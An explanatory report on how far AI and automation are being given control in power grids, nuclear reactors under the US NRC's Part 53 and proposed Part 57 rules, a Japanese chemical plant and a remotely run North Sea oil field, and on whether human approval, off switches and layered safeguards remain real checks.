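GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lets engineers ask questions in ordinary language, such as what would happen if a certain line went out of service. A language model turns the question into steps and calls conventional power-flow software to do the calculations. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) reports tests with six language models on standard model grids of up to 300 connection points. All six solved the 118-point case every time, though the paper also mentions occasional factual errors in the replies. GridMind can change a simulated grid but has no control over a real one, and the paper describes it as a co-pilot that supports operators without replacing them.

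California's grid operator, CAISO, uses language-model agents in its daily work to review requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service. It receives more than 700 of these requests a day across much of the western United States. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, flag anomalies and answer questions with citations. Reviewing a day's outages used to take about 40 hours of analysts' time. Some agents start work automatically when something changes on the grid, but they only analyse, monitor and advise, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, gives no error rates.

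Other grid organisations are also keeping people in charge of actions. The French transmission operator RTE has connected AI agents to its simulation software, and Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, want a person to validate every critical action. They would also withhold tools that alter the network model's structure from control-room users, who don't need them. Slides in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, show an alarm assistant that proposes restarting a data link and waits for the operator to answer yes or no. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists obstacles to using the laboratory's tools in control rooms, including confidential data that developers can't train on and extreme events that are missing from the models' training data.

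### Where AI issues commands

On 12 June 2026, solar output surged in Xinchang County in eastern China and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. An AI dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operation of two 35 kV and three 10 kV lines, which ended the reverse flow. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes the agent as trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. The article does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands or could have stopped them. The pilot runs on a local distribution grid, where a mistake would affect far fewer people than one on a national transmission grid, but State Grid Zhejiang plans to expand it within the province.

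In Shenzhen, AI has taken over some of the checking that grid dispatchers used to do. A language model filters alarms before they reach the dispatchers, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that calls the model an assistant. The alarms that one dispatcher had to watch fell from about 750 a day to fewer than 50, but dispatchers can't act on alarms they never see. The model also reviews switching orders, the written instructions for operating equipment, in a little over ten seconds instead of the 30 minutes a dispatcher needed. It is also part of the process that automatically restores power after faults on 10 kV equipment, which now takes 1.5 minutes on average.

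Reports on other Chinese systems are less clear about how much authority the AI has. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a platform at a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan handles forecasting, dispatch and trading, but does not explain who approves its schedules. The same article describes electric cars in Chengdu that feed power back to the grid, with AI setting the charging times within limits on range and battery level that the owners choose. China Daily (2025) reports that an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" in Jiaxing helped a human dispatcher deal with a fault after a typhoon.

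In Chinese grid dispatch, AI still usually only advises. Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants, says in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that current law can't assign responsibility for the tools' errors, so a grid that puts reliability first can't make full use of them. Some researchers want to widen AI's authority gradually. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports on a South China University of Technology plan that starts with specialised assistants for demanding tasks and ends with AI agents coordinating dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The agents could choose only from a set of safe actions.

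### What happens when the advice is wrong

There is little direct evidence of how grid operators use AI advice. A US national laboratory developed a method to measure how operators use a neural network's recommendations when equipment might fail. It records how long they take, how many changes they make, how far the grid remains outside its limits, and their heartbeat, as a sign of mental effort. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tried the method on one participant, which is enough to test it but not to give an error rate.

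Research in other fields distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments in aviation and monitoring found both with conventional automation, long before today's AI tools. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

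Recent studies suggest that people often resist advice too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made people rely more heavily on the AI's answers. It did not make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase.

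Experience and motivation also seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found none tested experts on work that resembled their own, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know the grid and are responsible for it, though none of the participants in these studies was running a control room.

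### RAND's simulations

RAND, a US research organisation, studied a different danger, that AI could harm a grid when many companies use it at once. Its "operators" are companies that generate electricity or buy it for groups of customers, and no control-room staff appear in the model. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, gave each company a payoff from its own costs or revenue, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between supply and demand on the whole grid. When its turn comes, a company picks a new level of generation or demand with this probability:

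probability of option a = exp(T × payoff of a) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available options

A higher T makes a company more likely to choose the best option, but there is always some chance that it will choose a poor one. The researchers then gave some companies AI, modelled as a change to one part of the model at a time. A company with AI could either consider every possible level instead of only those near its current one, act more often, lose contact with the network less often, or choose the best option more reliably. The researchers varied the number of adopters, up to twelve generators and twelve buyers, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

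Only the wider choice of options caused problems. When few companies had AI, the total payoff rose steadily. Once six or more companies of each type had it, the payoff in some runs fell much lower and stayed there. A company that can choose any level occasionally makes a very large mistake, and the next company to act may be unable to make up for it. Companies without AI can only make small mistakes, so they steady the system.

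Restricting AI users to options near their current level prevented the collapse, but the total payoff settled lower than in the runs with only a few unrestricted AI users.

The study has considerable limits. No real AI system made any of the decisions, and the model does not include overloaded lines or spreading failures. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and in their version the grid sometimes fell to the worse level even before they introduced differences between companies with and without AI. The model does not represent understanding, although RAND's popular summary says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. RAND recommends human oversight, or keeping AI in non-critical roles. The simulations support limiting what AI can do more directly than they support requiring human approval, because they include no approval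 step.

### Whether approval is a real check

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that judges, doctors and others who decide about people's lives may have control in name only, because an AI system can redirect their attention and confidence before they exercise any judgement. A grid operator who picks from a list of plans is in a similar position, since the list may omit a better plan.

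GridOptions has several defences against over-reliance. Operators have an evening to decide, know most of the plans already and see the evidence for and against each one. They also study the problem before they see the solutions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a similar technique, which reduces over-reliance by asking people to make their own decision before the AI's recommendation appears. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking an answer is much easier than working it out alone.

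Requiring human approval does little to catch problems the AI misses. At CAISO, reviewers can reject a warning that makes no sense, but they will catch a problem the agents missed only if they keep looking at requests the agents did not flag. Khuhro's article presents human reviewers as a second line of defence against missed events, but they are likely to do less of this independent checking the more time the system saves them. Shenzhen's alarm filter raises the same problem, and the dispatcher there has nothing to approve.

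The value of human approval also depends on how often operators reject good advice. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and operators catch 8 of them, cutting the number of unsafe actions from 10 to 2. If they also reject 5% of the other 990, they lose about 50 useful recommendations, some of which might have prevented an overload. The tests at TenneT and the US laboratory don't provide either rate. A grid company could measure both by mixing flawed plans with sound ones in simulator training, without telling operators which were which.

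## US rules for reactors that do not need an operator to stay safe

The grid still depends on operators to carry out most of the actions that software recommends. US nuclear rules that took effect on 29 April 2026 allow for plants that rely on natural physical processes and automatic equipment to keep an accident under control, without anyone having to act. People at these plants keep fewer powers, including the power to shut the reactor down. The staffing rules refer to "automation" without distinguishing conventional controls from AI.

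### What operators do at a conventional reactor

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Operators in the control room adjust its power, mainly with control rods that absorb the particles sustaining the reaction. They also watch temperatures and pressures, test safety equipment and direct staff elsewhere in the plant. If a reading crosses a limit, a conventional protection system inserts the rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trigger this shutdown with a manual switch.

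Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown because radioactive material inside it continues to decay. An hour later it gives off about 1.5% of full power, or 45 MW in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, so cooling has to continue. Automatic equipment starts the emergency pumps, but operators at a conventional plant then have to check that the cooling works, choose water supplies and deal with failures. They can also make things worse, as they did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators there thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

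The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, wrote its older staffing rules for large plants. They require a site with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, all individually licensed. Candidates must make at least five control changes that affect the chain reaction and pass an exam that the NRC administers and grades, according to the agency's replies to public comments on the new rule (NRC, 2026). After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also introduced the shift technical advisor, who helps the crew recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions.

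### Two classes of plant under Part 53

Companies can apply under the new rule, 10 CFR Part 53, or under the older ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 sets no minimum crew. Each applicant proposes a staffing plan, which the NRC must approve before it licenses the plant to operate.

eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), the online text of the regulation, defines a self-reliant-mitigation facility as a plant whose safety analysis credits no human action in handling an accident. Crediting an action means counting on it to show that the outcome will be acceptable. Any plant that does not qualify is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. To count as self-reliant, a plant must meet five criteria:

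- It stays within the rule's safety limits without anyone acting to control an accident.
- A systematic assessment of its risks also shows acceptable results without human action.
- No function needed for safety depends on a credited human action.
- No credible human mistake can disable its safety features, and equipment failures do not create a credible need for manual operation.
- It has adequate layers of protection without any important human action.

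Suppose two reactors lose their coolant pumps. In the first, an operator has two hours to open a valve to a backup cooling system. The plant is interaction-dependent because its safety analysis relies on the operator doing this. In the second, hot coolant rises and cooler coolant sinks, and this circulation carries heat to the vessel wall and the air outside without a pump or a valve. Engineers call this passive safety. The second plant could be self-reliant even if an operator had a valve to speed up the cooling, because its safety does not depend on that valve.

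The draft wording could be read as requiring every layer of protection to work without people. Partly in response to a public comment, the NRC changed it so that it would not discourage companies from giving operators extra ways to help. The agency also distinguished self-reliance from automation. A plant can run automatically in normal operation and still be interaction-dependent if one rare accident requires a person to act.

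The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, suggested adding a time limit to the criteria, either 72 hours or seven days without operator action. That would have been a form of the time test, with a deadline late enough that people could probably meet it. The NRC refused, because lasting an arbitrary number of days does not show that a plant will reach a safe end state without credited human action.

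The NRC was less clear about whether software can replace the operator. One commenter proposed adding "digital software/controls" to the features that can protect a plant against human mistakes. The NRC rejected the change because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design. But in another reply, it said applicants could meet the criteria "through automation, inherent design characteristics, or another method". A company could propose a self-reliant plant that uses automatic controls, but it would have to show that no credible human error could disable them. That is probably harder to show for software that staff can reconfigure than for coolant that circulates by itself.

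### The generally licensed reactor operator

The people who run a self-reliant plant are called "generally licensed reactor operators". The regulation itself licenses anyone whose job may involve moving the controls, once they have completed the plant's training and passed its exam, so they don't have to apply to the NRC. The company reports its operators' names once a year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence for violations.

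| | Older rules | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew size | Minimum in the regulation | Company proposes, NRC approves | Company proposes, NRC approves; must allow continual monitoring |
| Licence | Individual | Individual, valid for six years | General, comes with the job |
| Initial exam | NRC administers and grades it | NRC approves it and may let the company give it | NRC approves the exam programme but not each exam |
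| Medical exam | Every two years | Every two years | None |
| Staying in practice | Work on shift | Work on shift | Simulator time can count |

One commenter wanted these operators to hold a licence similar to that of other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC replied that these operators have little effect on safety and so need less oversight, though drug and alcohol rules still apply to them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, by contrast, complained that the new licence did not seem to save much administrative work. The NRC estimated the saving at about $2 million per facility.

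Bainbridge's concern about fading skills applies to these operators, since someone at a plant that stays safe without an operator might never handle a serious fault. The company proposes how often to re-examine its operators, and the NRC must approve the programme. Operators at all Part 53 plants must also have access to an engineering expert for situations that no procedure or training covers. The expert must know the plant and have a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence, but can be off-site. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued against insisting on a degree, but the NRC kept the requirement because it believes people with technical degrees are better equipped to work out the cause of an unfamiliar problem.

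### The powers that people keep

Under eCFR's text of section 53.805, generally licensed operators must be qualified to:

- understand plant data, including reactor readings, and evaluate emergency conditions
- start a reactor shutdown from the necessary locations
- dispatch and direct operations and maintenance staff
- carry out their part of the emergency plan
- notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities
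- carry out maintenance controls and keep track of the plant's configuration
- keep radioactive releases within limits
- handle administrative tasks, follow the plant's technical limits and judge whether equipment is fit for use

The regulation also covers the plant's design, because operators need more than training to use these powers effectively. They must be able to receive plant data, dispatch staff promptly, carry out the emergency plan at once and start a shutdown immediately.

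eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), the section of Part 53 on running a plant, reserves the controls for licensed operators and supervised trainees. "Controls" here means equipment that directly changes the chain reaction or the power level. A licensed operator must also be present to supervise fuel loading and can have no other duties at the time, unless the plant is refuelling while it runs.

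In an emergency, a company may break a condition of its licence if public safety requires immediate action and it can see no permitted action that would protect people equally well. At a plant that does not need an operator to stay safe, a generally licensed operator must approve this first. The operator therefore has the authority to set aside the plant's normal limits when something unexpected happens, even though the safety analysis does not rely on the operator.

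The shutdown requirement originally covered only self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at interaction-dependent plants might work off-site and have no immediate way to stop the reactor. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes of plant. Operators must be able to start a shutdown "from their location", which does not have to be a control room.

The NRC says self-reliant plants "may or may not be continuously staffed", but someone must continually monitor a fuelled reactor and be responsible for it at all times. Some designers want operators to do other work around the site as well. The NRC cites this as a reason to review how people will work as well as what is on their screens, because an operator out in the plant might not hear an alarm in the control room.

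### Who can refuse a demand for power

Load following means adjusting a plant's output to match the demand for electricity. Part 53 uses the term only for automatic changes, in which an intermediary system passes the demand to the plant. An outside signal can therefore change a reactor's power without an operator touching the controls.

The regulation permits this if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet:

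- an automatic protection system with stricter limits than those that normally protect the reactor
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

The regulation requires only one of these, so a company can choose an arrangement in which no person screens the demands. If a grid company's software requests an increase from 60% to 100% of full power while a faulty pump limits the reactor to 80%, an automated control system could stop the increase at 80%. The operator would be on the loop, able to shut the reactor down but not asked to approve each change. The regulation does not specify whether the automated control system must be conventional or could use AI.

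During load following, the regulation also lifts the requirement for a licensed operator to monitor plant conditions whenever equipment other than the controls could affect the reactor's power. The reactor must still be monitored continually under the staffing plan. But an operator may not have time to catch a bad demand before the reactor responds, so the automatic refusal has to be reliable.

### Staying safe without people and being impossible to stop

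Part 53 permits plants that stay safe without human action, as long as people can shut them down. A sealed reactor with no outside control might survive every accident in its safety analysis, but its owner could not stop it if the analysis had missed a fault or an attacker had changed the reactor's settings.

Self-reliant plants restrict human control in one way, because their safety features must withstand credible human mistakes. An operator who misreads an instrument should not be able to defeat the cooling, as operators did at Three Mile Island. Operators can still shut the reactor down, even when the automatic systems detect nothing wrong.

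A remote operator's use of that power depends on accurate data and a working communications link. If the link fails during an accident that the designers analysed, the plant should stay safe because its design does not rely on the operator. In a situation they did not foresee, the operator might be the only one able to recognise the danger, but without the link would have control in name only. Even after a successful shutdown, the plant's own cooling must still remove the heat from radioactive decay.

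### What Part 57 would add

In April 2026 the NRC proposed another rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. Microreactors are small enough for factories to build in large numbers. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two limits a reactor must meet to qualify. An accident must not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan, and the reactor must not contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

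The NRC's summary *Proposed Part 57* describes a rule that would let companies include remote or autonomous operation in their applications. Staffing and qualification requirements would reflect the smaller role that operators may have. Where no operator action is critical to safety, companies could propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes. The NRC would also rely on targeted inspections instead of placing full-time inspectors at each plant, which would remove another group of people who might notice a problem.

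Devanney, a critic who read the full proposal, concludes in *Part 57* that a plant could in theory have no staff on site if the NRC approved. A plant would count as "operator independent" if it needed no operator action to keep the radiation dose outside its boundary below the limit. Generally licensed operators could then run it, and the company would not need a simulator at each plant.

Part 53 already lets one person operate several reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for a way to run remote sites from a central control facility, and the NRC changed the wording so that an individual licence can cover facilities in different places if they belong to the same company. The NRC refused to issue licences covering all reactors of one design regardless of owner, because procedures and training differ between companies. At existing plants, everyone licensed for more than one reactor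 holds a licence for reactors on a single site.

Under Part 57, a single operator could theoretically run a whole fleet of reactors with nobody on site, according to *NRC Part 57*, an October 2026 explainer by genathekernel. The rule would make this legal, but that isn't evidence that one person could do it well. The same question arises with driverless trucks.

Part 57 was still a proposal when the explainer was published, though the comment period had ended on 15 June. The NRC had specifically asked for views on remote and autonomous operation, so those provisions could change before it issues a final rule.

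### The case for needing fewer operators

Supporters of the new rules argue that a reactor that cools itself is safer than one that depends on a crew making the right decisions under pressure, and that it removes opportunities for mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* presents the proposal as a test of whether regulators can match the burden of their rules to the actual risk. POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* quotes the head of the NRC's advanced reactor office as saying the risk is closer to that of today's research and test reactors.

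Staffing also costs more per unit of electricity at a small plant. If covering every shift takes five crews of four operators, a 1,000 MW reactor needs one operator for every 50 MW. A 5 MW microreactor with the same crews would need four operators for every megawatt, making its electricity very expensive.

The NRC expects the largest savings from Part 57 to come from quality assurance requirements, however. POWER Magazine puts the total savings at between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how economists discount future savings. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026) reports that a participant at a public meeting in May asked how the agency had worked out that 90% of the savings come from these requirements. Having fewer operators could matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of tiny reactors, but it accounts for at most a small part of the official estimate.

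### Objections

Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted Part 53 to require a manager on each shift with authority over everything happening at the plant. Keller argued that nuclear plants are exceptionally complex to manage and that the causes of early major accidents reflect this. The NRC called a single mandatory position overly restrictive and said it would examine each plant's division of responsibilities instead.

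Another commenter, Romney Duffey, questioned the analysis that determines whether a plant counts as self-reliant, asking how anyone could decide how much backup a plant needs when risk assessments have limited capabilities and do not cover every scenario. The agency answered that it would judge each application separately. This does not solve the problem of unforeseen events, such as the cascade that brought down the Iberian grid. A passive reactor has far fewer ways to fail than a national grid, but its designers could still overlook one.

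Participants at the May meeting raised similar doubts about Part 57. One asked whether the dose limit would apply to each reactor or to the total from several connected together. Another asked whether cybersecurity protections would remain, which matters more if operators send commands remotely. A third said the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert safety panel, had written in a letter that the rule was too broad.

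When a plant does not rely on operators to stay safe, its safety depends more on the people who check its design before it runs. The NRC has been losing some of these reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

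The advisory committee may also review less. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published in November would limit the committee to legally required reviews and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The agency's chairman says the change will direct the committee's expertise where it matters most. A reactor with no staff on site would presumably qualify as novel at first, but might not once there are many of them.

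## A chemical plant and an oil field run with few people

Natural processes can keep a self-reliant reactor safe without an operator, but most chemical plants and oil platforms need a series of safeguards, including human operators. Two companies are now reducing what those operators do. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, lets an AI system move two valves on a distillation column. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to run three offshore platforms from its offices in Stavanger, mostly with conventional automation.

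### AI control of a distillation column

The column is in a plant at Yokkaichi that belonged to the chemical company JSR until 2022. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level to keep the product pure, and the plant saves energy by using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. A rain shower can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air.

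Conventional controllers could not do this, because the most common kind performs poorly when several disturbances occur at once. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura and was sponsored by Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the AI.

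Yokogawa had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It learned to control the column by trial and error on a simulator, where mistakes could not spoil butadiene. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers next compared the model's choices with past operating data, including records of times when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers trained it further.

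The system then spent six months recommending valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. The engineers let it move the valves itself only after those six months.

The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, through temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had under manual control. ENEOS then formally adopted the system, which has been in use for more than four years. All these results come from the supplier and its customer, who both have reasons to present the project as a success.

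Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the model handles changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. A later customer story, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new and more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. A model trained on a simulation may fit the real plant less well after each modification, so someone has to check it every time.

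### Switching the AI off

The AI controls only the two valves, and fixed rules limit what it can do with them. The plant kept its existing alarms, its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. Operators can stop the AI at any time and go back to the conventional control system.

During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned to ask if it was all right to stop the AI, a member of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's customer story. It was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of, which made them nervous. They had a working off switch, but they could not tell whether an unfamiliar move was clever or a mistake, and they did not feel free to act on their doubts without asking. Nobody took over during the trial, so they evidently left the AI running.

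Operators have since become comfortable with the system, and one staff member calls it 100% reliable. Their confidence is based on years of good results, but it also makes them less likely to question the system when it does something unusual.

If the AI is switched off, operators must again adjust the valves every quarter of an hour, a job that conventional control could not do. The plant's staff say that a person cannot operate both valves at once. After four years of watching the AI, operators may have lost the skill, as Bainbridge warned. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason to welcome the AI, but those staff know best how to run the column without it. If their successors run it badly, the most likely results are wasted steam and impure butadiene, because other equipment protects the plant against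 accidents.

### Layers of protection

Sakura told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Engineers in process plants arrange these barriers in layers, so that each one can stop a problem that got past the one before. The table uses invented numbers to show four layers for a vessel that could burst if the pressure rose too high.

| Layer | What happens | How often it fails |
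|---|---|---|
| Normal control | A controller adjusts valves to keep the pressure near its target | Once in 10 years |
| Alarm and operator | An alarm sounds and the operator closes the inlet | 1 time in 10 |
| Safety instrumented system | Separate sensors and logic close a shutdown valve | 1 time in 100 |
| Relief valve | The pressure itself forces a valve open and releases the contents to a safe place | 1 time in 100 |

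The figures for the first two layers are close to what Britain's safety regulator, HSE, accepts. Its guidance on control systems lets a company claim at best one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for control equipment that is not part of a safety system. HSE typically assumes that the operator fails 1 time in 10, which matches the tenfold limit for the alarm at the petrol depot. A company can claim 1 failure in 100 only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work.

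The vessel bursts only if all four layers fail, so the risk is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

That is once in a million years. An AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi belongs in the first layer, so it may make that layer fail less often, but it does not add a fifth layer.

### How a shared failure defeats several layers

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the safety instrumented system in the example all use the same pressure gauge, and the gauge sticking at a normal reading causes half of the control failures. When it sticks, the controller lets the pressure rise, no alarm sounds and the shutdown valve stays open. Only the relief valve is left:

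0.05 per year × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

The vessel would now burst about once in 2,000 years, 500 times the rate first calculated. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge disabled the alarms in the same way. Relief valves are valuable partly because they work on a different principle and need no gauge, software or electricity.

An operator is often less independent of the controller than the table implies. In slides from 2016, HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory includes the operator's actions in the basic control system and says a company can claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for that system as a layer of protection. A company that counts the controller and the operator as separate layers may be counting the same gauge and screen twice.

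Duplicate equipment can also fail from a shared cause. Two identical valves may corrode at the same rate, or the same technician may adjust both of them wrongly. Engineers use β for the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11–20% for different types of safety equipment, compared with 5–7% in the industry's 2013 data handbook. The value for shutdown valves rose from 5% to 12%. The rates varied widely, and some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment.

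Suppose engineers add a second, identical shutdown valve to the vessel, and each valve fails 1 time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 demands. The chance with shared failures is roughly:

β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)²

If β, the share of valve failures that come from a shared cause, is 5%, both valves fail about once in 1,700 demands. At 12%, they both fail about once in 780. The second valve still helps, but far less than its price might suggest. Making one valve a different type, or having a different crew maintain it, could help more than adding a third identical valve.

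An attacker can also try to defeat several layers on purpose, and the 2017 Triton intrusion reached a plant's safety controllers.

### Moving an oil field's control room to Stavanger

Yggdrasil is a group of nine oil and gas fields spread over about 60 kilometres of the North Sea. Aker BP is building three platforms there. Hugin A will process oil and gas, and will have drilling equipment and living quarters. Munin is an unmanned production platform, and Hugin B is a wellhead platform that will normally have nobody on board. All three platforms will get their electricity from land.

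Yggdrasil has not produced oil yet. By July 2026, Aker BP had installed the subsea power cable and connected the development to the Norwegian grid (Offshore, *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project*). The upper part of the Hugin B platform left its construction yard the same month (Offshore Engineer, *Hugin B Platform Topside En Route to North Sea Development*, 2026). In late October, Aker BP still expected to start production in summer 2027 (Offshore Engineer, *Aker BP's Profit Climbs 50%, Major Projects on Track for 2027 Start-Up*, 2026). The expected cost has grown from 120.8 billion Norwegian crowns in 2023 to 195 billion. Offshore Engineer's *Costs Rise for Aker BP's Yggdrasil and Valhall-Fenris Oil and Gas Projects* (2026) attributes part of the latest increase to the extra resources needed to meet the 2027 deadline.

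Operators in Stavanger will start, run and shut down the platforms, wells and seabed equipment. Staff there will also plan maintenance and operate some of the offshore cranes. Lars Høier, who led the project for Aker BP, told Beckman (2024, *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*) that the control system is conventional. It will use automated sequences, in which one command from an operator sets off a series of steps, such as the steps for starting a well. Aker BP plans to use AI outside the control system. Its *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* promises AI agents for maintenance and planning from the first day, and a high degree of autonomous operation as a long-term ambition.

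People still have to go offshore to maintain and repair equipment. Munin has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck, so crews will stay on a ship and cross to the platform by a gangway that compensates for the waves. The gangway is also their main escape route, according to *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), an article by Ulstein, the shipbuilder adapting the ship. Hugin A has only 42 cabins. It will be staffed for the first few years, but Aker BP wants to eventually leave it empty for four weeks out of every six.

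### What the Norwegian regulator found

Kristian Bay Næss, Aker BP's head of operations for Yggdrasil, says staff in Stavanger can start, run and safely shut down the entire process plant without any manual work offshore. The plant has not started yet, so he is describing its design. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, audited the control room from 26 to 29 May 2026 and found four breaches of its regulations.

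One finding concerned the automated sequences. Havtil (2026) counted about 1,800 of them, most for work on wells. Aker BP had no written criteria for developing, testing and using them. Staff told the auditors that each sequence should be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. The company had tested individual sequences on a simulator, but it had not tested how operators cope when several run at once, which may make it harder to follow each one and stop it in time.

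Aker BP plans eventually to have two operators in the control room, who will run the whole area and also deal with faults and accidents. A 2025 workload analysis found that the job could be mentally demanding and that some of the operators' tasks could conflict. It identified high workload as a risk even though it assumed that digital tools still in development would work as intended. If they don't, the operators will have more to do than the analysis assumed.

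By the time of the audit, Aker BP had built the control room and decided how many people would work in it, but it could not show Havtil that it had based the design on adequate, up-to-date studies of how people would work there. A 2024 review had barely considered the new digital systems and recommended another review. The company planned to carry that out once the platforms were running, when it would be expensive to fix the problem if two operators proved too few.

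The auditors could also clearly hear the conversations of support staff, who sit beside the control room behind a partition that does not block sound. Safety representatives, whom workers choose to look after their interests, had raised the problem. The representatives had not taken part in assessing how all the new systems together would affect the operators' safety work, and Havtil found that Aker BP had not given employees a proper chance to participate.

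A separate audit of Munin and its accommodation ship found six more breaches, including missing or inadequate requirements for what to do if an escape route is lost, for getting from the crane cabin to the ship, and for making sure crews are competent before offshore work begins (Havtil, 2026). An unmanned platform exposes fewer people to danger, but visitors have fewer ways to leave it.

Both audits took place about a year before the planned start, when Aker BP still had time to correct the problems. The regulator asked the company for its plans by 31 August 2026.

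### If the link to shore fails

Unlike a power grid, an oil platform can usually stop when it loses contact with its operators. Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* requires valves that cut off the flow of oil and gas to and from the platform and its wells, and a shutdown system that works independently of other systems. If a fault could prevent the shutdown system from working, the system must put the platform into a safe state or keep it there. Stopping costs money, but a platform that meets these requirements can reach a safe state without instructions from shore.

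People must also be able to start an emergency shutdown by hand from several points on the platform, and from the control centre. The control centre button must work without the programmable parts of the system, so that a software fault cannot disable it. Havtil's guidelines allow the emergency shutdown system to connect to other systems only if their failures cannot harm it.

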